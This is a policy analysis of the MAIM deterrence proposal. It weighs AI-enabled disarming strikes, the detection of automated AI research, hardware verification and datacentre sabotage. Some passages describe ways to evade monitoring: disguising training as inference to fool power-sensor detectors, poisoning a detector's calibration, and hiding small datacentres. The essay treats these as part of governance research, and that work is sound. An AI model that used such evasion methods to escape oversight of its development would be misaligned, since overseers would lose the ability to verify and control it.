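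Unlike the Aztecs, who could not have destroyed Madrid, a country nine years behind in AI may still be able to destroy its rival's cities. If it can, it has not been dominated in the sense that MAIM requires, which makes Wildeford and Delaney's third doubt the most important.

### What a disarming strike would have to do

Lalwani described three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. A state could destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A real attempt would probably combine all three.

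Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, co-wrote a 2018 report there on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war, based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. According to Government Executive (2018), the report found that AI promised to improve one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons quickly, and that the threatened country might then rethink whether to build more weapons or strike first. More recently, Geist has argued that some of the problems involved in a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that even an extremely advanced AI could not solve them in any useful amount of time. Winter-Levy, who reported this argument to 80,000 Hours, was not sure he would go that far, but he agreed that the problems are very hard.

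### Submarines

Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the hardest part of most arsenals to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely largely on low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and which must be picked out from the noise of commercial shipping. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

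AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement leaves a faint wake that satellite radar may pick up. Software might recognise a pattern across thousands of these readings that no human analyst would notice. Underwater drones could extend the search, and hackers could try to break into the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines.

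In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes how a state might find and track submarines. A large constellation of radar satellites would scan for wakes day and night in any weather. Other satellites would send laser pulses into the water, which can reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres when the sky is clear. Because satellites would catch only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found.

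Winter-Levy sees those drones as a weak point. Most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. An attacker would need an enormous number to cover even part of the ocean. Sensors near a rival's coast would be exposed to sabotage. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, where their own navies can protect them. A defender can also jam signals or create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

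Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who works through these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. That forecast is less reassuring if the tenfold speed-up in AI research spreads to other fields, because 20 years of progress in detection might then take two. But the defender could take some countermeasures before it has its own superintelligence, and some countermeasures are cheap.

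A temporary advantage also has a precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

Finding most of the submarines would not be enough, because one survivor could do terrible damage. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In a hypothetical example, if a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

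### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and move at night or beneath cloud. Present-day AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available.

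An attacker does not need to know a mobile launcher's exact location, because it can hit the whole surrounding area with nuclear warheads. AI helps by improving surveillance, which shrinks that area. If a launcher can travel at 60 kilometres an hour and was last seen 30 minutes ago, it could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If it was last seen five minutes ago, the circle is about 80 square kilometres, or 36 times smaller. (Roads and terrain would reduce both areas.) The attacker would need correspondingly fewer warheads.

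The same geometry helps the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast can hide in four times the area. Lalwani cited work by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear analyst formerly at Carnegie, on other ways to hide. A country can cover stretches of road with netting or build dummy launchers that look and behave like real ones. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites overhead and move its launchers during the gaps in coverage. That would be provocative, and the seeker could respond with new methods.

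AI may also make deception easier. According to the bookseller Kraina Książek's summary, Geist's book on AI and nuclear warfare describes fakery so cheap and effective that "fog-of-war machines" could fool even the smartest opponent. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for one of the superweapons that might erode mutual assured destruction. Such deception could also help deterrence, because a country that can fake the position of its launchers is harder to disarm. But a country that can fake signs of peace might hide its preparations to attack. The defensive use looks easier for a state with fewer resources, since a defender needs only to create doubt, while an attacker has to remove all of it.

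### Missile defence

Even if a missile defence faced only the missiles that survived a first strike, it would have to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. It would have to destroy them within about 30 minutes, the time a missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Lalwani said American defences might well stop a single missile, but their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage. Winter-Levy mentioned a system under discussion in Washington that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but it would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

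AI could predict missile trajectories faster, help design lighter interceptors and get better at telling warheads from decoys. Telling them apart would require reliable data on the decoys, and a rival that knew it was being watched could make its missile tests misleading. Winter-Levy cited work by the physicist Laura Grego on how this contest between attack and defence might develop. An attacker can send missiles from unexpected directions or use hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre in flight. It could also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate government could try to smuggle a bomb into its rival's territory.

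The larger difficulty is cost. Acton and Panda note that the United States has historically needed to fire several interceptors to be reasonably sure of destroying one warhead, so an adversary can add warheads much more cheaply than the United States can add defences. McNamara made the same objection to Nike-X. Acton and Panda expect Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, to provoke Chinese and Russian build-ups well before it seriously weakens either arsenal.

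Pimpale thinks AI could make missiles cheaper to intercept than to build. By the mid-2030s, he argues, automated research could cut the leading country's costs of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence is uneconomic. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, building more would make sense. The leader might then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States considered in the 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles and abandoned as too expensive.

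His illustration assumes that the interceptor's price falls by a factor of 100, from $10 million to $100,000, but he forecasts only a tenfold cut. At that price, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and a defender that had to fire three interceptors at each missile would still pay three times as much as the attacker.

Even a tenfold cut looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's own evidence. At the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of the original costs would remain, so total costs would fall only twofold or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale anticipates this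 objection. He argues that much of the production cost is white-collar labour too, and that many components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. His example is the star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where security clearances and paperwork push up wages and prices.

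A state that leads in AI might not need its interceptors to be cheaper than the weapons they stop. If AI made its economy many times larger than its rival's, it could afford to spend three dollars for every one the rival spent. But the rival would see the interceptors being built and would have years to build missiles, torpedoes or something else.

### Command systems

A state that could not destroy its rival's weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars, airborne command posts and radio networks. AI might make it easier to track the mobile parts. It would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, because even a direct nuclear hit may fail to destroy the bunker.

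Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Nuclear powers have good reason to protect their command and control networks better than almost anything else they own, and they use separate systems running on different software. Delaney notes that they can also disconnect the most important systems from outside networks. But modernisation may introduce weaknesses that older equipment did not have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable with more than 60 participants from the AI and nuclear fields, notes that AI is already part of some command and control systems, and that proposals to add commercial technology raise new questions about reliability.

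Pimpale also thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but suggests that they could delay it or make officials doubt it. He cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities. A delay of a few minutes could matter, because a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. On this view, a cyberattack could give the other parts of a first strike more time to work, though it would not prevent retaliation by itself.

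An attacker would have to rehearse on a model built from incomplete intelligence, because the victim might mistake a rehearsal against the real network for the start of a war. Even if the attack cut off the leadership, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

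### Doing it all at once

A disarming strike would have to succeed against all of these targets, and against fixed silos as well, within minutes. Silos are easy to find but take a lot of firepower to destroy. China is building hundreds of silos, and Acton and Panda describe a common planning rule of two warheads for each one. Under that rule, striking 300 silos would take 600 of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States now deploys, not counting any aimed at Russia.

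Strategists disagree about how successful a strike on an enemy's nuclear weapons would have to be. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, even a strike that destroys 90 per cent of them is a disaster for the attacker, because the enemy can retaliate with the rest. The US Department of Defense put China's stockpile in 2024 in the low 600s, so such a strike would leave China with about 60 warheads. American policy has long favoured damage limitation instead, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that planners should try to reduce the number. Acton and Panda do not try to settle the argument because there is so little evidence, as nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 80 years.

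This dispute matters for MAIM because it bears on whether strategic monopoly is a matter of degree. If the damage-limitation school is right, a state could gain a great deal of power over its rivals without being able to disarm them completely, because its threats would become more believable as its expected losses fell. If the classic theory is right, even a superintelligence that found nine-tenths of a rival's weapons would change little.

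In either case, a leader would have to trust the AI enough to act. Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system knew with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might doubt it, and only a war could show whether it was true. Until now, leaders have also had to accept that a first strike would kill tens of millions through fallout. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken, because very accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands, assuming no retaliatory weapons get through.

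A rival would also get much less warning of better analysis than of new hardware. Better analysis of data that the United States already collects could improve its targeting without anyone abroad noticing, while a worldwide satellite network or a missile shield would take years to build, visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a lead in AI needs industry behind it, and count domestic chip and drone manufacturing among the measures that protect a state's power. Sudden improvements could therefore come mostly in finding targets and breaking into networks, while the hardware needed to follow submarines and stop surviving missiles would come slowly.

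According to Winter-Levy, if AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt, there will be dangerous periods in which one side is exposed. He expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the leader down even if the technology arrives overnight, but he and Lalwani still want governments to take the possibility of a very fast advance seriously. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic, arguing that nuclear weapons only give a state time to make its forces more resilient, and that a state without a comparable AI base will not do this quickly enough. The specialists' objections seem stronger over a few years, because the defender needs only a few surviving weapons and has cheap ways to protect them, but the essay's argument is harder to dismiss if the gap in AI keeps widening for decades.

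### When fear is enough

A state might attack a rival's AI project even if the project could never have produced a strategic monopoly, because the state must decide whether to attack before it can know what the project will produce. RAND's 2018 report warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". The Federation of American Scientists describes the resulting pressure as a choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. Pimpale expects that, before the projects they fear are finished, governments worried about their deterrent will build more weapons, rely more on launching at the first warning, and target their adversaries' AI and chip industries.

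Measures that preserve a deterrent can themselves be dangerous. Winter-Levy gave the example of a government that lets lower-ranking officers launch missiles because it fears that hackers will cut off its leaders. This makes retaliation more certain, but it also increases the risk of a mistake by one of those officers.

Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, though he grants that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. That expectation would not necessarily lead China to attack. In the early nuclear era, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union and China both went on to build large arsenals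 without suffering such an attack.

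## Could rivals recognise a dangerous project in time?

Fear of a rival's superintelligence may give a government a motive for sabotage, but the government also has to know which project to sabotage, and when. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that a state must detect and respond to dangerous AI development within the "breakout time", the time a rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If detection takes six months, the threat of sabotage can work when breakout takes two years but not when it takes three weeks, however good the saboteurs are.

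### The proposed red line

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Hendrycks gave an example of a red line in a post on X, which MIRI quotes. His example was an intelligence recursion, in which a fleet of thousands of AIs does fully automated AI research. He wrote that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

MIRI objects that this line is drawn almost as late as possible. By the time thousands of AIs are designing their successors, the developer already has most of what it needs. The same model might write ordinary software by itself, which other governments would tolerate, and soon afterwards build a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Because the two are so close, a rival state would need better surveillance and faster responses than MIRI thinks are practically achievable.

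Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that critics fear. Nobody has run a full recursion, so both figures are forecasts. Even on the slower forecast, the developer could make a lot of progress before a rival responds. In the example in section 3, a recursion makes research ten times faster. If a rival's spies take a month to notice it, its analysts take another to agree on what they are seeing, and its leaders take a third to decide, the developer will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace.

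### Creeping up to the line

Hendrycks's line also depends heavily on the word "fully". A developer that keeps a few people in the process has not crossed it, even if those people do very little. In 2024, a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested a similar line, that no AI should be able to improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), it remains unclear what would count as meaningful approval. A manager who signs off on a thousand AI-designed experiments in one morning has approved them in some sense, but could not have examined each one closely.

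MIRI expects developers to approach a recursion gradually, as each new model speeds up AI research a bit more than the last. Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest how this might look. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But the average rise was about four percentage points a month, and a foreign government following the figures would have found no particular day on which to object. As with Schelling's wading child (section 1), each step is small, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a datacentre over one of them.

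The same figures give Hendrycks some support. The change took months, and anyone could read about it. At a steady four points a month, Claude would need another year and a half to lead all of the work, which is a fair amount of warning, though the pace may not stay steady. But Anthropic chose to publish the figures, and a company that expected sabotage once its AI led 50 per cent of the work would have a good reason to stop publishing before reaching that level.

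### Judging a model from outside

A government might try to watch for dangerous abilities instead of a dangerous activity. MIRI argues that this is hard, partly because companies can get closer to automated AI research without aiming at it. A model that programs better than any before it will probably be better at AI research too. A red line around the relevant abilities would therefore have to cover most advanced AI development, including the kind that *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to let countries continue safely.

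Developers have trouble predicting what their models will be able to do. MIRI gives the example of finding software vulnerabilities, where companies have not been able to forecast how good the next model will be. Models also improve after the main training run, through further training and through "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, so a test at the end of training can miss what the model will be able to do six months later. Barnett and Scher point out that other states could probably see a huge training run coming and sabotage it, but may get almost no warning if a little extra training of an existing model is enough to make it dangerous.

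METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into a related difficulty in 2026. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR can write longer tasks, and a model that exceeds a test's range is not necessarily able to run a recursion. But METR's specialists could test the model directly, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

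A rival government may not be able to try a model that its developer has not released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had not released. Rival governments could study the manuscripts, but they could not find out what else the model was good at.

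### What spies would have to watch

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to follow a rival's progress. His first objection is to their emphasis on computing power, chips and datacentres, which are bulky and fairly easy to count. Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph those.

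His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and developed for considerably less than American companies were spending on their best models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. But DeepSeek announced R1 itself, so the episode shows that American officials could misjudge a rival's efficiency, which is a smaller failure than missing a recursion.

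Progress may also come too fast for anyone to interpret. Arnold cites Bostrom's "fast takeoff", in which AI leaps ahead within minutes, hours or days, and he doubts that espionage or inspections could keep up. Even the possibility of a fast takeoff adds to the risk of attack. A government that sees hints of a breakthrough will lean towards attacking at once if it thinks that waiting for better information could mean permanent subjection. Its rival can work this out too, which brings back Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack (section 1).

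Rivals would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on the most advanced models, plus several in Europe, and some of them spread their work over many sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China for now, because security at Western labs is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Many Chinese firms publish their models openly, which helps American analysts, but only with the models the firms choose to release. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help when development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might not arrive until after AI has crossed the dangerous thresholds.

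Spying can also make relations worse. A spy who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may well learn something about how to build it, and the victim cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also wants to look further behind than it is, so Arnold expects disinformation, perhaps produced using AI. The superpowers gave each other's spies some leeway during the Cold War, but he notes that botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation.

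### When most alarms are false

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing until too late. These risks depend on how common dangerous projects are and how good the spies are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 200 large AI projects, ten of them dangerous. Intelligence agencies flag nine of the dangerous projects, but they also wrongly flag 19 of the 190 harmless ones. Only nine of their 28 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are real. Most alarms are false, even though the agencies judge 90 per cent of each group correctly, because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones.

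With the invented numbers from section 2, a government would attack even if an alarm had only a 32 per cent chance of being right. A rival's finished superintelligence would do the government 80 to 100 units of harm, so the expected harm from holding back is 26 to 32 units. That is more than the 20 units of retaliation that sabotage might bring. About two times in three, the attack would hit a project that threatened nobody.

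A state under observation still benefits from restraint, since a harmless project has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm and a dangerous one has a 90 per cent chance. Repeated checks reduce this benefit. If the agencies review every project once a year and their errors are independent, a harmless project has a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within five years. By Schelling's reasoning about assurances, a state that expects to lose its datacentres anyway has less reason to keep its project harmless.

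A second check would make the alarms much more reliable. If the agencies ran an equally good, independent check on the 28 flagged projects, it would confirm about eight of the nine real alarms but only two of the 19 false ones, so four in five of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, the agencies would miss one more dangerous project and lose time, which matters a great deal during a recursion. The second check would also add little if it relied on the same satellite images or the same deceived informant as the first.

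### Is this a problem with MAIM or with the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that governments that cannot see each other's progress will be frightened in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least comes with measures to calm them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that MAIM would make matters worse, but it does not show that deterrence would hold, because a threat that depends on seeing the rival's project fails if nobody can see it.

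They also defend vague red lines by pointing to cyberattacks. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although American generals have not said how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The law also works with vague words like "reasonable". But when a power grid fails, the victim knows at once, and the only uncertainty is how much damage is too much. A government watching a rival's AI may be unsure whether anything has happened.

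A reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* when commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article granted that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than mutual assured destruction. The reader thought states would eventually have to address this, but that it was not a problem yet because security is terrible and there are few frontier datacentres. That seems about right for the large American datacentres of 2025. It is less convincing for China, if Arnold is right that its labs are much harder to infiltrate.

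### Threats before inspections

Inspections could supply much of the missing information, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage (section 2). MIRI calls this circular. A state that threatens a project has to say what would trigger an attack and be able to detect the trigger when it occurs. If it needs inspectors to do that, it cannot yet make the threat that is supposed to get them admitted.

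The one solution MIRI sees, with reservations, is for a state to threaten things that are easy to find, such as ordinary datacentres or assets unconnected with AI, until its rival agrees to inspections. MIRI thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. Anything the rival disclosed under such pressure would also need careful checking.

States could also make a refusal to admit inspectors the red line, since a state knows when its inspectors have been turned away even if it doesn't know what is happening inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points to a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where others may presume that a country that won't cooperate is hiding a violation. This works best once an agreement exists. Without one, a country has many innocent reasons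 to keep foreigners away from its most valuable technology, so a refusal is weak evidence and the false-alarm problem returns.

The circle is probably looser than MIRI suggests, because states' intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI developers. A state with partial information could make a crude threat, use it to win limited access, and then make a more precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point when they say that transparency would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But the rival would have to stay easy to spy on in the meantime, and a government that has just been threatened has a strong reason to tighten its security.

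### Hiding a project

How easily states can spot a rival's dangerous project depends partly on how large the project has to be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a datacentre can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building its size. One automated system cited in the paper used satellite images to identify every datacentre in its sample above 10 megawatts, but it missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

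Counting chips leaves gaps as well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has located the datacentres that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if an owner is actively hiding them, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They work from public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

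An underwater data centre would be a difficult place to hide an AI project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could technically train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Few manufacturers can make the pressure vessels, and other states can track the ships that lay power cables, so rivals have the best chance of catching such a project during installation.

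More efficient algorithms could make such exotic sites unnecessary. If the computing power needed for a dangerous project halved every year (another invented rate), a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in three and a half years. Satellites stop being reliable at roughly that size. Training methods that need little communication between chips would also let a developer spread the work over many small sites, which would help protect it from attack (see section 5). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a deterrence regime to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving.

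A hidden project with a tenth of the chips would probably fall behind an open one. That is reassuring if the danger is one country getting far ahead of another, but much less so if the danger is a project losing control of its AI, which can happen even to one that isn't in the lead.

Barnett and Scher suggest that states agree early to avoid secrecy, for instance by tracking the location of all AI chips or prohibiting datacentres in bunkers and on submarines. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips that owners already have are harder to track, and there will be more of them the longer governments wait.

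### What inspectors could check by 2026

If a rival let inspectors in, they could use six layers of evidence described by Baker and colleagues. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But in 2025 nobody had built or seriously tested many of the technical tools, and Baker and colleagues expected determined states to get around them until research had advanced a good deal. The methods that rely on people were closest to ready, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

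Some preparation for verification is simple. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, because a power meter for the whole building is of little use if other work there also uses a lot of power. They also advise against putting AI datacentres on military bases, where inspectors might see secrets unrelated to AI.

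The sensors have improved. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second stretches. Their software distinguished training a model from running a finished one (inference) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The most effective disguise mixed small updates to part of a model into long stretches of inference. The software detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

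Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looks like on a chip and flagged any departure from it, so that inspectors would not need to guess how somebody might cheat. The system detected all 188 episodes in which he alternated hidden training with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a datacentre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. However, one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run would produce.

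Kimpson also found that adding a minute and a half of training to a calibration recording of about 28 minutes reduced the system's detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, without causing any false alarms on permitted work. An inspector would therefore have to be sure that the operator behaved honestly during calibration, when there is no working detector yet to check this.

Other tools are further from use. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that log a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a datacentre. An auditor could later demand the data and check that it matches the fingerprint. Their design does not need a processor that both governments trust, which would remove one source of argument, but they have not yet built a demonstration device. Cryptographic proofs might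 one day let a developer show what it had computed without revealing its model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems to solve before that becomes practical.

Almost all of these methods need access to the rival's buildings, so they cannot help with the first threat, which is meant to win that access. They also do not quite measure what Hendrycks wants to forbid. A probe may show that a chip is training a model, but AI companies train models all the time, and the current it measures looks the same whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. The AIs doing the research would be running inference, much like a model that serves customers. To find a recursion, inspectors would have to read the project's code and records or talk to staff who know whether people are still making the decisions, and there will be fewer such staff as the company automates more of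 its research.

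## Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a government that finds a rival's dangerous project in time could disable it fairly easily, and their case for deterrence rests on "the relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage". But a damaged project can recover, and a government that expects to recover from each attack can still expect to finish. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably impose only delays and costs, and doubts that a delay would deter a state that believes world dominance or its own survival is at stake. The effect of sabotage therefore depends on how fast the victim recovers as well as how much the attacker breaks.

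### What an attack would destroy

A training run is easy to damage but also easy to repair. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after a crash or a power cut they can reload the latest copy and lose only the work done since. MIRI adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training and would plausibly notice interference well before training ends.

Quiet tampering could delay a project more than an open attack would. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes tampering somewhat harder to detect. Engineers who don't know when the tampering began don't know which saved copies to trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run lasts 90 days and the developer saves a copy every day. An open attack on day 80 destroys at most a day's work. If tampering began on day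 20 and the engineers discover it on day 80, they lose 60 days, and if they can't tell when it began, they may have to start again.

If a project's developers never discover the sabotage, they finish with a worse model than they should have. That would be the most effective kind of sabotage, but it would do little for deterrence, because a government that blames a disappointing model on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's willingness to interfere and will probably try again.

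Attackers can also target the hardware, by making chips fail more often or by disrupting cooling and power. The owner then has to repair or replace the damaged equipment. MIRI doubts that a cyberattack could reach all of a country's AI chips, since they differ in design and belong to different organisations. An owner who noticed the attack spreading could switch off the power.

The speed of recovery then depends on how quickly new chips arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the possible targets, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a blockade of the chip supply could last for months or years (section 2). Cutting off new chips as well as attacking the ones a project already has could turn a short interruption into a long one. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (section 4), so an attack on its factories would hurt every country that buys its chips,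 possibly including the attacker.

Destroying a datacentre with missiles would do the most lasting physical damage, but the developer would keep its staff, their knowledge, and any code and models stored elsewhere. Iran's attacks on commercial datacentres in the Gulf in 2026 are the best available evidence of how long recovery takes.

### Datacentres under attack in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires did further harm, according to *Iranian strikes on Amazon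 data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (Associated Press, carried by WTOP News, 2026). The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these could not stop drones.

AWS divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE (Goel, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, 2026). AWS estimated at the time that fully restoring power and connectivity would take "at least a day" (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026).

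More than six months later, AWS still could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones. The Reuters report *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, published in the Times of Israel, adds that AWS had exhausted every option for recovering data that Bahrain customers had not moved in time. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The original strikes were not the only cause, because the war continued. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* mentions a later cruise-missile strike on the Bahrain site.

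The attacks did much less harm to most customers than to the buildings. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions after the first attacks, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. Several Emirati banks had temporary problems with their apps and phone lines, although The National could not establish that the damage at AWS was the cause. The attacks caused little disruption elsewhere in the world.

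Iran disabled datacentres belonging to one of the world's largest technology companies, and both sides of the argument about MAIM can use this as evidence. Some of the datacentres remained out of use for months, and Iran is far weaker than the United States or China, which suggests that a superpower could do at least as much. But most of the work continued elsewhere.

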